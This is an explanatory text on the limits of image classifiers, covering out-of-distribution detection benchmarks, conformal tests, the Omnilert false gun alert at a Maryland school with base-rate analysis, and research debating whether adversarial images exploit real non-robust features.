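Li and colleagues report that scores based on logits did no better than chance at telling ImageNet pictures from pictures of striped things in the Textures collection. But Bitterwolf and colleagues note that the striped pictures often show zebras, which are an ImageNet category, so a network that confidently answers "zebra" for them is right. Repeating the test without zebras would show how much of the result remains. The dogs labelled "truck" still support the general point, because the classifier has no dog category.

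The opposite mistake, using a category from training as the unfamiliar one, can make a detector look worse than chance. In 2026 Balachandran tested a detector on scanned documents, with memos as the unfamiliar category, and got an AUROC of 0.326. A result well below 0.5 is suspicious because it means the score ranks the two groups in the wrong order fairly reliably. The training documents had included memos. After Balachandran removed them and retrained the network, the AUROC was 0.911.

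### New kinds of object or new kinds of picture?

Yang and colleagues suspected that differences in picture style explained part of the detectors' success. They built ImageNet-OOD from the full ImageNet so that new objects would appear in the same kinds of photograph as familiar ones. They removed every category that contained an ImageNet-1k category or belonged to one, left out all living things because WordNet classifies them inconsistently, and spent 20 hours choosing the rest by hand. This left 31,807 images in 637 categories.

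Most of the apparent progress in detecting new categories disappeared on ImageNet-OOD. On an earlier test set drawn from a different source, three newer scores had beaten maximum softmax probability by 3.3, 4.3 and 5.5 points of AUROC. On ImageNet-OOD, the same three scores differed from it by 0.7, 0 and -0.3 points, and none of the eight alternatives beat it by more than 0.9 points.

Style affected the scores more than novelty did. Yang and colleagues compared photographs of new objects with ImageNet-R's renditions of familiar ones. The energy score had an AUROC of 0.39, so in 61% of random pairs it ranked the rendition of a familiar object as less familiar than the photograph of a new one. Maximum softmax probability did better, at 0.48, but was still below chance.

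In another example, the researchers zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich. The network still labelled it "ostrich" with 98% confidence. By one of the newer scores, the original photograph was more familiar than 99% of the images in ImageNet-OOD, but the zoomed-in version was more familiar than only 62% of them.

Yang and colleagues also applied the scores to networks with random weights instead of trained ones. Such a network has learned nothing from any image, so the AUROC should be about 0.5 for any test set. It was about 0.5 for ImageNet-OOD, but the scores rated blurred pictures as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar. So some of what these scores detect is unrelated to what a network has learned.

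Deciding what a detector is for is also difficult, because some engineers want to find new categories and others want to catch any wrong answer. On ImageNet-OOD, maximum logit was 0.7 points better than maximum softmax probability at separating new categories from old ones, but 2.8 points worse at separating all wrong answers from correct ones. Yang and colleagues found that maximum logit ranked the new objects no lower than maximum softmax probability did. Its small lead came from ranking misclassified pictures of familiar objects higher, whereas someone looking for errors would want them ranked lower.

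### Evidence in favour of detectors

But the dog test was a hard case, and detectors often do much better. Researchers call unfamiliar images "near" if they resemble the familiar categories and "far" if they differ more obviously. *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) lists results from a public leaderboard for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.76 on near images and 0.85 on far ones. SCALE, which rescales the features before computing an energy score, reached 0.81 and 0.97.

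These gains depend on the network. Guglielmo and Masana found that the average AUROC of SCALE fell from 0.90 with the ResNet-50 to 0.60 with a small ConvNeXt, because its formula relies on features never being negative, and many newer designs produce negative ones. Their own method sorts an image's features by size and replaces each value with the average for that rank among familiar images before computing the score. It scored between 0.81 and 0.87 on all five ImageNet networks, so its best result was lower than SCALE's, but its performance varied less between networks.

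An engineer may also be able to choose a suitable score without seeing any unfamiliar images. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) found that the best scores depend on how tightly a network clusters its categories. They used measurements of this clustering in one kind of network to predict a shortlist of good scores for another kind. The best score on each shortlist reduced the performance gap from the best available score by 55% to 80%, compared with always using the strongest single score, but an engineer would still have to pick one from the shortlist.

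Another approach uses models pretrained on images and text. CLIP, like the OpenCLIP program used in the ImageNet audits, learned to match pictures with captions, so its features have to distinguish many things that no short label set includes. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared three classifiers: an ordinary one, CLIP given only the category names, and a small classifier trained on CLIP's features. They also averaged the probabilities from all three. The table gives the AUROC on near and far unfamiliar images, using maximum softmax probability as the score.

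| Familiar categories | Ordinary classifier | CLIP with names only | Classifier on CLIP's features | All three averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.78 near, 0.87 far | 0.75 near, 0.89 far | 0.77 near, 0.89 far | 0.82 near, 0.93 far |
| Textures | 0.72 near, 0.87 far | 0.60 near, 0.86 far | 0.81 near, 0.96 far | 0.78 near, 0.97 far |

Averaging helped in most cases, probably because the three classifiers make different mistakes. Near images remained difficult, and CLIP with names alone did poorly on unfamiliar textures, which are unlike the everyday objects it handles well.

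Larger networks also help. Li and colleagues set a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images. Maximum softmax probability then missed 83% of ImageNet-OOD images with a small network trained on ImageNet, and 56% with the largest network they tested.

Part of the improvement may come from having seen the "unfamiliar" objects before. Li and colleagues saw a sudden jump in performance on ImageNet-OOD for networks pretrained on the full ImageNet, the source of those pictures. Bitterwolf and colleagues looked for a similar effect on NINCO and found no clear sign that pretraining helped more with categories it had included. If prior exposure does explain the gain, a pretrained model would handle dogs easily but might struggle with an object that nobody had ever photographed.

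### Rejecting the unknown

In open-set recognition, a classifier has to label familiar images correctly and reject all others. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) reported that rejecting images with a low softmax probability helps somewhat, but doesn't solve the problem. Most later methods look for a lack of familiar features. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) criticises this approach because it consistently misses images whose novelty lies in features that the network doesn't represent well. For example, a pine marten with all the features of a cat would be accepted as a cat, even if it also had features that cats lack.

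*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the last layer discards some useful information. A feature that doesn't help to separate the familiar categories gets a small weight, so it has little effect on the logits, though it might reveal an unknown object. The paper's method uses the features both before and after this weighting. It did better than earlier methods on several kinds of network, and it did worse when either set of features was removed. The method may recover information that the last layer suppresses, but not information that the earlier layers never extracted.

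Conformal tests put a guarantee on one kind of error. The tester sets aside $n$ familiar images, computes their scores $s_i$, and compares them with the score $s$ of a new image:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \le s\}}{n+1}$$

*ConfHit* (2026) gives a general version of this formula. If 19 of 999 familiar images score no higher than the new one, then $p$ is 20/1,000, or 0.02. A tester who flags every image with $p$ of 0.05 or less will flag at most 5% of familiar images on average, whichever score they use. An unlucky choice of the images set aside can push the rate higher, so *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describes a stricter threshold that keeps the rate below the limit with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

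The guarantee doesn't cover how many unfamiliar images the test will catch. If dogs had the same distribution of scores as familiar images, the test would flag about 5% of them too. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) notes that limiting false alarms often makes a test worse at detecting real outliers. The guarantee also requires new images of familiar categories to come from the same population as those set aside, so a change from day to night could invalidate it even with no new category.

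A related method outputs a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) explains that this probability holds on average, not for every image. In a test from *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026), one picture in ten was distorted. The sets contained the correct label for 90% of all pictures, but those from standard methods did so less often for the pictures that the classifier handled least reliably. A set drawn from "airplane", "cat" and "truck" cannot contain the correct label for a dog.

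### What a score can say about one image

Suppose an archive has 10,000 images, and 100 of them belong to a category missing from the label set. An engineer uses maximum softmax probability to detect unfamiliar images and sets the threshold to accept 95% of familiar ones. At that setting, the method missed an average of 66.5% of unfamiliar images in Li and colleagues' tests of 14 networks on three test sets. With the same miss rate, the detector would flag about 34 of the 100 unfamiliar images and 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones.

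A flagged image therefore has about a 6% chance of belonging to a new category. An unflagged image has a 0.7% chance, hardly lower than the 1% chance before the detector was applied. If half the images in the archive belonged to new categories, a flagged image would have an 87% chance with the same detector and threshold. Interpreting a score as a probability of novelty therefore requires some idea of how common new categories are.

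The 495 false alarms would include cluttered scenes, blurred pictures and odd views, which may deserve attention for other reasons. In tests with CIFAR-10, Jaziri and colleagues found that scores that were good at separating familiar images from unfamiliar ones were much worse at identifying what kind of unfamiliar image each one was.

Even a correct flag shows only that an image doesn't fit the list. Mao, Yao and Luo (2018), in *Distribution Networks for Open Set Learning*, pointed out that most research had tried to detect new categories without telling them apart. If a detector flags a dog, a horse and a frog, it gives all three the same label. To find a new category, someone has to show that several of the flagged images belong together and differ from everything on the list. Astronomers faced this problem when they searched the Hubble archive.

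## A bag of chips reported as a gun in a Maryland school

At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, a false alarm led police to draw their guns on 16-year-old Taki Allen, who had been eating Doritos with three friends after football practice. The alarm came from Gun Detect, a program that searches the pictures from a school's security cameras for objects resembling firearms. The Virginia company Omnilert makes the program, which most people also call Omnilert.

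The accounts of that evening, 20 October 2025, come from parties with different interests. The school district and the police issued a joint statement eight days later. Maryland's inspector general for education investigated after several complaints and reported in November 2025. On 17 November 2026, the four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual school and police officials. Their claims in the lawsuit are still only allegations.

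The times in this table are from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a facilitator from the police department review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, who calls the local police precinct because school hours are over |
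| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

In the lawsuit, the students allege that eight officers ran towards them, several with guns drawn, then handcuffed and searched all four (Simpson, 2026, *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*). The officers found no weapon, and one of them remarked, "It's the Omnilert."

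### What set off the alert

The inspector general wrote that the system "did not detect a single blue potato chip bag" as a threat, although most headlines said that the software mistook a bag of chips for a gun. In the passages that The Baltimore Banner quotes, the report attributes the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which was near his hip or pocket and held something that stuck out slightly beyond the fingers. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) summarises the finding as a combination of the hand movements, the object's position and its reflective surface. Omnilert also cited the lighting on the bag. Allen told Griffin (2025) that he put the bag in his pocket when he finished eating. The camera may have caught that movement, but nobody has confirmed it.

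The headlines and the inspector general's account differ little, because the object in Allen's hand was still the bag. A gun detector has no label for chip bags, so it can only score how much part of a picture resembles a gun. The same bag lying flat on a bench might have scored close to zero.

The inspector general's explanation is plausible but needs testing, because the network may have responded to something other than what looks gun-like to a person. This probably happened with the tagging program that reported sheep on empty hillsides.

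The finding on racial bias has a similar weakness. Allen is Black, and his grandfather believes the system picks out Black people. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the inspector general looked into such claims and found no evidence for them. According to The Baltimore Banner, the reason given was that the software analyzes only a moving object, not a person's race or gender. But a program that receives no information about race can still make more errors with one group, for instance if the contrast between a hand and a dark object affects the score. Comparing false alarms per hour on camera for different groups of students would test for bias more directly.

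### What the inspector general's percentages mean

Omnilert's monitoring staff review what the software flags before anything goes to a school. The inspector general found that this step filtered out 96% of the flagged objects. Of the alerts forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required notifying the police. If both figures apply to the same stream of flags, the monitors forwarded about 400 of every 10,000 flags, and fewer than four of those required notifying the police.

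The lawsuit uses the second figure to claim that more than 99% of alerts were false positives. Matthews points out that this does not follow, because some alerts showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Whether to notify the police is a judgement about danger, and an alert can be right about the object even when there is no danger. For example, "gun" is a reasonable label for a picture of a student carrying a replica pistol to a drama rehearsal, but there is no reason to notify the police.

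The figure can also mislead in the opposite direction. Hoodline (2025) describes a later Omnilert alert at nearby Parkville High School that brought the police, who searched the premises and found no weapon. So the share of alerts that needed the police could be higher or lower than the share that showed a real gun. To find the rate of misidentification, somebody would have to go through the forwarded alerts and record what each object was.

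The Baltimore Banner reports that staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023. Real guns probably made up only a small part of them, because even a very good detector would produce mostly false alarms in a place where guns are rare.

### Thresholds and base rates

A detector of this kind issues an alert when a score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more guns but causes more false alarms. The base rate, meaning how often a gun is actually in view, also matters.

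Take an invented detector. A gun is visible once in every million camera-hours, the detector catches 95% of visible guns, and it raises one false alarm per 10,000 camera-hours. That sounds excellent, since a single camera running day and night would raise a false alarm only about once in 14 months. The share of alerts that show a gun is

$$P(\text{gun}\mid\text{alert}) = \frac{g\,d}{g\,d + f} = \frac{0.000001 \times 0.95}{0.000001 \times 0.95 + 0.0001} \approx 0.0094$$

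where $g$ is the number of visible guns per camera-hour, $d$ the share of them detected, and $f$ the number of false alarms per camera-hour. In a million camera-hours there is about one real detection and 100 false alarms, so a gun is present in about 1% of alerts.

The district says Omnilert uses more than 7,000 of its cameras (the inspector general counted 9,500). If 7,000 cameras ran around the clock, they would log a million camera-hours in six days, and this invented detector would raise about 17 false alarms a day. The example also assumes that a gun is visible roughly every six days, which is probably too often. If guns were ten times rarer, only one alert in a thousand would show a gun.

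The next table varies the threshold and keeps the base rate at one gun per million camera-hours. These numbers are invented too.

| Threshold | Visible guns detected | False alarms per million camera-hours | Alerts that show a gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Medium | 95% | 100 | 0.9% |
| High | 70% | 10 | 6.5% |
| Very high | 40% | 1 | 29% |

In the last row an alert is worth taking seriously, but the detector misses most guns. Better detection alone would hardly make alerts more reliable. At the medium threshold, catching every gun instead of 95% of them would raise the share of alerts that show a gun from 0.94% to 0.99%. Cutting false alarms to a tenth while still catching 95% of guns would raise that share to 8.7%.

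This is why companies have people review the software's alerts before they reach the school. If monitors at the medium threshold rejected 96% of the false alarms and kept every real gun, about 19% of the forwarded alerts would show a gun. In Baltimore County, fewer than 1% of the alerts that monitors forwarded needed the police. Guns there may be rarer than in the example, or the software may raise more false alarms. Omnilert's monitors may also forward anything they are unsure about, which would be sensible if they expect the district to check again.

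### A score of 90%

The students' lawyers allege that the system reported to the school "a 90% probability of a gun being on campus" (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, *Lawyers’ Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched*, 2026). This seems hard to reconcile with the details above. But if the software did produce that number, it could still have been working normally on a picture that had less than a 1% chance of showing a gun.

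Suppose that engineers test a detector on pictures of objects, half of which are guns, and that 90% of the pictures scoring 0.9 do show guns. The score is then accurate for that collection. Because the two kinds of picture are equally common there, a score of 0.9 must be nine times as likely for a gun as for a harmless object. Now the engineers install the detector in schools, where only one in every 1,000 objects it scores is a gun. The odds that an object scoring 0.9 is a gun become

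$$\frac{1}{999} \times 9 \approx 0.009$$

or a chance of about 0.9%. This is a case of label shift, and Omnilert could correct the number if it had a rough estimate of how rare guns are. The order in which the software ranked objects would stay the same, and so would the trade-off between misses and false alarms, but staff would see "1%" on the alert.

The number of pictures also matters. If the software looked at one picture per second from each of 7,000 cameras, it would score about 600 million pictures a day. Even if only one harmless picture in 50 million scored 0.9 or more, the district would get about 12 false alerts a day. A hand moving towards a pocket passes through many positions, and a single one that resembles a hand holding a pistol could trigger an alert. Training also tends to make scores overconfident, so a score of 0.9 may have meant less than a 90% chance of a gun even on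 the engineers' own test pictures.

### Was it a mistake, a shift or a system working as designed?

Allen had no gun, so by that standard the alert was a mistake, and Omnilert called it a "false positive" in a statement quoted by Government Technology. But not everyone who saw the images rejected the label. The three reviewers who cancelled the alert took about two minutes. According to the lawsuit, Omnilert's monitors had looked at the alert and passed it on, and the principal watched the video, enlarged the image and reported it anyway. Omnilert said the bag looked like a gun in the picture, but Allen disagreed when police showed it to him. None of these people judged the image blind, and each had been told to look for a gun, so their disagreement is weak evidence of how ambiguous the image was.

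A change in lighting or camera may have caused the false alarm. The sun set in Baltimore at about 6:20 p.m. that day, so by 7:04 the benches were probably under artificial light, which can put bright streaks on a shiny bag. That would be a distribution shift only if the training pictures included few such scenes, and Omnilert has not published what they contain. A shift would produce more false alarms per camera-hour after dark, or at particular cameras, than in Omnilert's own tests.

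The district's superintendent said that the program "did what it was supposed to do", and Omnilert also said that the system had responded as designed. This is compatible with a false positive if the software is designed to flag anything doubtful for people to check. But it is a rather weak defence of the software, because any false alarm would fit that design. It would mean more if Omnilert had stated beforehand how many false alarms per camera-hour to expect and what share of visible guns the system would miss, because the system's performance at Kenwood could then be checked against those figures.

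A re-enactment could test the inspector general's account. Someone would sit on the same bench at the same hour, in front of the same camera running the same version of the software, and vary whether the hand moves, whether the object is near the hip or on the table, and whether its surface is shiny or matt. They would repeat each of the eight combinations many times, because no two movements are identical. If the alert needed all three cues, only a shiny object moving near the hip should set it off regularly. If a matt black phone set it off equally often, the reflections would not be necessary. The test should also include an empty hand and a replica pistol, since a detector that responds to both in the same way is responding to the pose.

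Neither Omnilert nor the district has published such a test, false-alarm rates by camera and time of day, the threshold in use, or a breakdown of what the forwarded alerts showed. Maryland's study of weapon detection in schools will not provide this information either. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025) says the study's published reports will leave out specific information about individual schools and school systems because state law protects it. The lawsuit may make some of the missing information public if it gets far enough.

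### The alleged miss at Antioch High School

In January 2025, nine months before the alert at Kenwood, a 17-year-old shot and killed a 16-year-old student, Josselin Corea Escalante, at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, and then killed himself. The school also had Omnilert. A student injured in the attack sued the company and its installer in May 2026, alleging that the system was running but failed to identify the handgun before the shooting began. According to Ars Technica, the student claims that Omnilert knew or should have known that camera placement, angle, distance, lighting and weapon visibility could cause it to miss a gun. One of Omnilert's founders declined to answer questions about the lawsuit, and no court has found the allegations to be true.

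The software may have been too sensitive in Maryland and not sensitive enough in Tennessee, in which case both errors depended on where the threshold was set. This would be true if the Antioch cameras had a usable view of the handgun and the software scored it just below the threshold. A lower threshold would then have caught the gun but also caused more false alarms everywhere. If the gun stayed in a bag or a pocket until the last moment, or was only a few pixels wide, no reasonable threshold would have helped. Camera recordings and the scores for those minutes would show which of these happened.

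The distinction also affects how to read an advertised detection rate. Suppose that a detector catches 95% of the guns visible to a camera, and that a third of the guns people bring into schools are ever visible. It then catches about 32% of guns. Staff can count false alarms by reviewing the alerts, but nobody learns of a missed gun unless someone finds or fires it, so a school can easily know its false-alarm rate without knowing its miss rate. The usual way to estimate the miss rate is to carry replicas past the cameras. Two incidents are not enough to estimate either rate for a company that reports having its system in more than 600 schools.

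### How a cancelled alert still brought the police

Reviewers had corrected the alert by 7:06, whatever the reason for it, so the armed response depended on what people did afterwards. Under the district's rules, only its school safety department may validate an alert and notify the police. Other staff receive alerts and cancellations for information only. The Kenwood alert went to 15 people, five from the school system and ten from the police department.

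The principal was one of those who received it by text message. According to the inspector general's report, the principal followed the link to the video, paused it to enlarge the image, tried to reach safety staff and spoke to the police. The principal told investigators that they noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the grounds. The report adds that looking at an enlarged picture on a phone could make someone overlook the text message cancelling the alert. The students' lawyers are more critical of the principal. In *Omnilert*, a page about the case, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law says that the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot of the original alert without checking whether it was still active.

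The message had also changed by the time it reached the patrol cars. A program had guessed that an object in a picture was a gun, and three reviewers had since rejected that guess, but the message now described "a suspicious person with a weapon". It did not indicate that the report came from software or that anyone doubted it. According to the lawsuit, the officers who responded had not seen the cancellation.

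The low base rate makes this kind of breakdown likely sooner or later. If reviewers correctly cancel 2,000 alerts, and someone misses the cancellation and calls the police in only one case in 1,000, the result is still two unnecessary armed responses. Halving false alarms would halve that figure, and so would halving the rate of missed cancellations, which is probably easier and doesn't require a better classifier.

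The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, having staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and training school executives and police twice a year. Investigators could not confirm that the original training had happened as described, because the district supplied no attendance records. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators in November 2025. These measures make a principal less likely to miss a cancellation, but WMAR reports that the inspector general also found that the district loses control of alert notifications once the police are involved. The students' lawyers want the dispatch system to record cancellations automatically, and dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending anyone. A dispatcher who checked after the principal's call at 7:17 would have found that reviewers had cancelled the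 alert 11 minutes earlier.

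## Adversarial images: malfunction or real patterns that people cannot see

The bag of chips at Kenwood High School was misclassified as a gun by accident, but researchers can also produce unexpected classifications on purpose, with pictures called adversarial images. Some are ordinary photographs with changes too small for a person to notice. Others, known as fooling images, look like television static or abstract patterns. In both cases, a computer has searched for a picture that a particular classifier labels in a chosen way, often with more than 99% confidence.

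The labels that a classifier gives adversarial images are plainly wrong by human standards, which suggests a malfunction. But some of the cues behind these labels also help classify ordinary photographs, so the classifier may be detecting real patterns that people can't see.

### Ostriches and television static

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues altered a set of photographs so slightly that they looked unchanged, yet AlexNet labelled every one "ostrich". Pixel values typically changed by about 0.65% of their full range.

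Random changes do much less harm than adversarial ones. In the same study, random noise caused no errors in a small network that read handwritten digits, but weaker changes designed to fool a different network made the small network misread 20% of the digits. Adversarial images also fooled networks trained on separate pictures, so overfitting to one training set could not fully explain the errors.

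In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that adversarial images work because networks behave much like weighted sums of their inputs. Suppose a classifier computes a label's logit by multiplying each of the 150,528 numbers in a small colour picture by 0.01 or -0.01 and adding the results. Changing every number by 0.005 in the direction that raises the logit increases it by 0.005 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 7.5, which multiplies the label's odds by more than 1,800. If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel and the logit typically moves by only 0.02.

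Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used a program that made random changes to artificial pictures rather than photographs and kept the ones that AlexNet labelled most confidently. Pictures resembling static reached 99% confidence for 45 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Pictures made of regular patterns did better overall, with a median confidence of 88% across all the categories.

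The patterned pictures often contained features of the category they were supposed to show. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. A few distinguishing features were enough to produce the classification, as when the network whose only categories were airplanes, cats and trucks classified dogs as cats.

Nguyen and colleagues suspected that a network assigns each category a far larger range of possible pictures than real photographs occupy. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, have since measured the difference. They collected images that a network assigned to one category with more than 90% confidence, and estimated in how many independent directions those images varied:

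$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the amount of variation in direction $j$. If the images vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, $d$ is 10. Each CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and $d$ was about 10 for real photographs of one category and about 3,060 for the images that an ordinary network accepted as that category. When the accepted images spread out in nearly every direction, any photograph of something else is likely to lie close to one of them, so a tiny change is enough to turn the photograph into an image the network accepts.

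Salvatore and colleagues made their images from random noise, which already varies in every direction, so the figure of 3,060 partly reflects the starting point. The network still accepted the resulting images. Across 18 networks, those harder to fool tended to have lower values of $d$, but even the most resistant had values far above those for real photographs.

### Training on labels that look wrong

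All this could mean that adversarial images exploit meaningless gaps in what a network has learned. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many of them exploit something useful. They defined a feature as any number computed from an image, scaled to have an average of zero. With two categories, let $y$ be 1 for a cat and -1 for a dog. A feature $f$ is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

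$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] > 0$$

It is a **robust feature** if it stays useful when an opponent makes the worst change $\delta$ from a set of permitted small changes:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\right] > 0$$

A **non-robust feature** is useful on ordinary images but fails this second test. Suppose a measure of ear shape averages 0.8 in the first formula, and the permitted changes can lower it by 0.1. It is robust because 0.7 remains. A faint texture that averages 0.3 is non-robust if the same changes can lower it by 0.5, because the average drops to -0.2 and the texture then indicates the wrong animal. Ordinary training does not include these changes, so it rewards both features, even though the texture is a shortcut like the grass in the sheep pictures.

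To find out whether networks really use such features, Ilyas and colleagues ran the following experiment.

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on correctly labelled pictures.
2. They altered each training picture very slightly so that this classifier gave it a different, chosen label. A dog still looked like a dog, but the classifier called it a frog.
3. They recorded the chosen label as the correct one, so the dog was now officially a "frog".
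4. They trained a new network on nothing but these altered and relabelled pictures.
5. They tested the new network on ordinary, unaltered pictures with their usual labels.

In one version, they chose the new labels at random. In another, they followed a fixed rule that, for example, relabeled every dog as a "frog" and every frog as a "horse". The table shows accuracy on ordinary test pictures from CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet.

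| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with labels chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule gave the lowest scores but provides the best evidence, because a network that learned only from what people can see in those pictures would label an ordinary dog "frog" and get nearly every test picture wrong. The 43.7% score must therefore come from the tiny alterations. If these had been only quirks of the first classifier, the new network could have learned them, but they would not have helped it recognise real frogs.

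The result for random labels is less clear, because a small alteration can also slightly strengthen a visible feature. With random labels, the visible content of the pictures no longer predicts the label, so the network might learn from even a slight trace of frog in the pictures labelled "frog". Under the fixed rule, a much stronger visible signal points to the wrong label and would outweigh any such trace.

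In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built training pictures that kept mainly the features used by a network trained to resist small changes. An ordinary network trained on these pictures was much harder to fool, even though its training included no adversarial images. A network's vulnerability to adversarial images therefore comes partly from the pictures it is trained on.

### Adversarial images without useful cues

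Other adversarial images seem to be mere quirks. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for alterations that would fool one network but not ten similar ones. They fooled the chosen network about 99% of the time but almost never fooled a newly trained one. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 with a fixed rule, using both the standard alterations and the new ones.

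| Limit on the alterations | Method | Also fool a new network | New network gives the correct label | New network follows the visible content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change to any one pixel value | Standard | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Change to any one pixel value | Nakkiran's | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Total change | Standard | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Total change | Nakkiran's | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

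The last column gives the share of ordinary test pictures that the network labelled by the false rule, for example calling a dog "frog". With Nakkiran's alterations, the network learned the rule from the visible content and hardly ever gave a correct label. Those alterations contained nothing that helps to recognise ordinary pictures.

Nakkiran also showed that a network can be easy to fool even when the pictures contain no non-robust features. The task was to tell nearly black squares from nearly white ones, with 10% of the training labels wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of almost half the range from black to white. But a network trained until it reproduced nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost every test picture after a change of 0.5% of that range. Stopping the training early prevented this, so the weakness came from fitting the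 wrong labels.

In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed that such faults can produce adversarial images. They had claimed only that useful non-robust features exist, so networks would still be easy to fool if every fault were corrected. They added that Nakkiran's results support a link between usefulness and transfer, because the alterations that taught a new network nothing also failed to fool other networks.

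Another critic, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new network was simply copying the first classifier, which had learned from correct labels. Engstrom and colleagues accepted that some copying occurs but pointed out that copying useless features would not produce a network that can classify ordinary pictures.

The reply was less convincing about how strongly networks prefer the hidden cues. Engstrom and colleagues said that networks trained under the fixed rule learned more from the non-robust features than from the visible ones. In Nakkiran's replication, this was true when the total change was limited (33.2% against 27.3%), but not when the change to each pixel value was limited (23.7% against 40.4%). Useful hidden cues exist, but how much a network relies on them depends on how researchers alter the images.

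### Can people guess the machine's label?

Some of the hidden cues may be partly visible to people. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that the average of alterations designed for many networks can contain recognisable shapes, such as a frog. Averaging probably removes the quirks of individual networks and leaves what they have in common.

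In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people could make sense of these images without such processing. They told participants that a machine had labelled some pictures, sometimes surprisingly, and asked them to guess its labels. When people saw one of Nguyen and colleagues' patterned images and had to choose between the machine's label and a random one, they chose the machine's 74% of the time. For most of the other experiments, Zhou and Firestone reported the share of participants who did better than chance, which was always above 80%.

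Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this figure is a poor measure of how often people and machines agree. When there were 48 labels to choose from, someone who matched the machine on two of 48 pictures counted as above chance. By this method, even blindfolded people would appear to have 45% agreement with the machine. The table compares the original figures with the average agreement that Dujmović and colleagues calculated from the same data.

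| Pictures | Options | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Agreement expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, with a random wrong label | 2 | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Patterns, with the machine's second choice | 2 | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Patterns, with all labels shown | 48 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Television static | 8 | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 | 89% | 16% | 11% |
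| Photographs with a small patch of noise | 2 | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Objects with a misleading surface texture | 2 | 83% | 60% | 50% |

With 48 labels to choose from, people matched the machine about five times as often as they would have by guessing. But nobody in that experiment, or in a variant that asked "What is this?", matched it on as many as half the pictures.

Dujmović and colleagues then tested how much the choice of wrong labels matters. They offered four labels for each of ten of the patterned pictures, so guessing would give 25% agreement with the machine. People agreed with the machine 49.8% of the time when the wrong labels were random, but only 28.5% of the time when the wrong labels shared some visible feature with the picture. For example, the wrong labels for a bright orange curve that the machine had called "volcano" were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp".

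This suggests that people often used colour or shape to rule out unlikely answers. Someone can prefer "volcano" to "penguin" for an orange curve without seeing a volcano. However, the researchers chose the competing labels by their own judgement, and some may have fitted the picture better than the machine's label. A fairer test would ask one group to write down what each picture resembles, then offer their most common answers as options to a second group.

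People's agreement with the machine also depended on the choice of image. Dujmović and colleagues had people pick the most and least convincing of five fooling images for each category. New participants agreed with the machine well above chance on the most convincing images and below chance on the least convincing, though the machine was equally confident about both. On static-like images that the researchers had made themselves, people did no better than guessing.

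Zhou and Firestone compared the task to seeing a dog in a cloud, where the cloud looks like a dog but nobody thinks it is one. They did not claim that people truly recognise the objects. A classifier with a fixed label set can't express the difference between looking like an object and being one.

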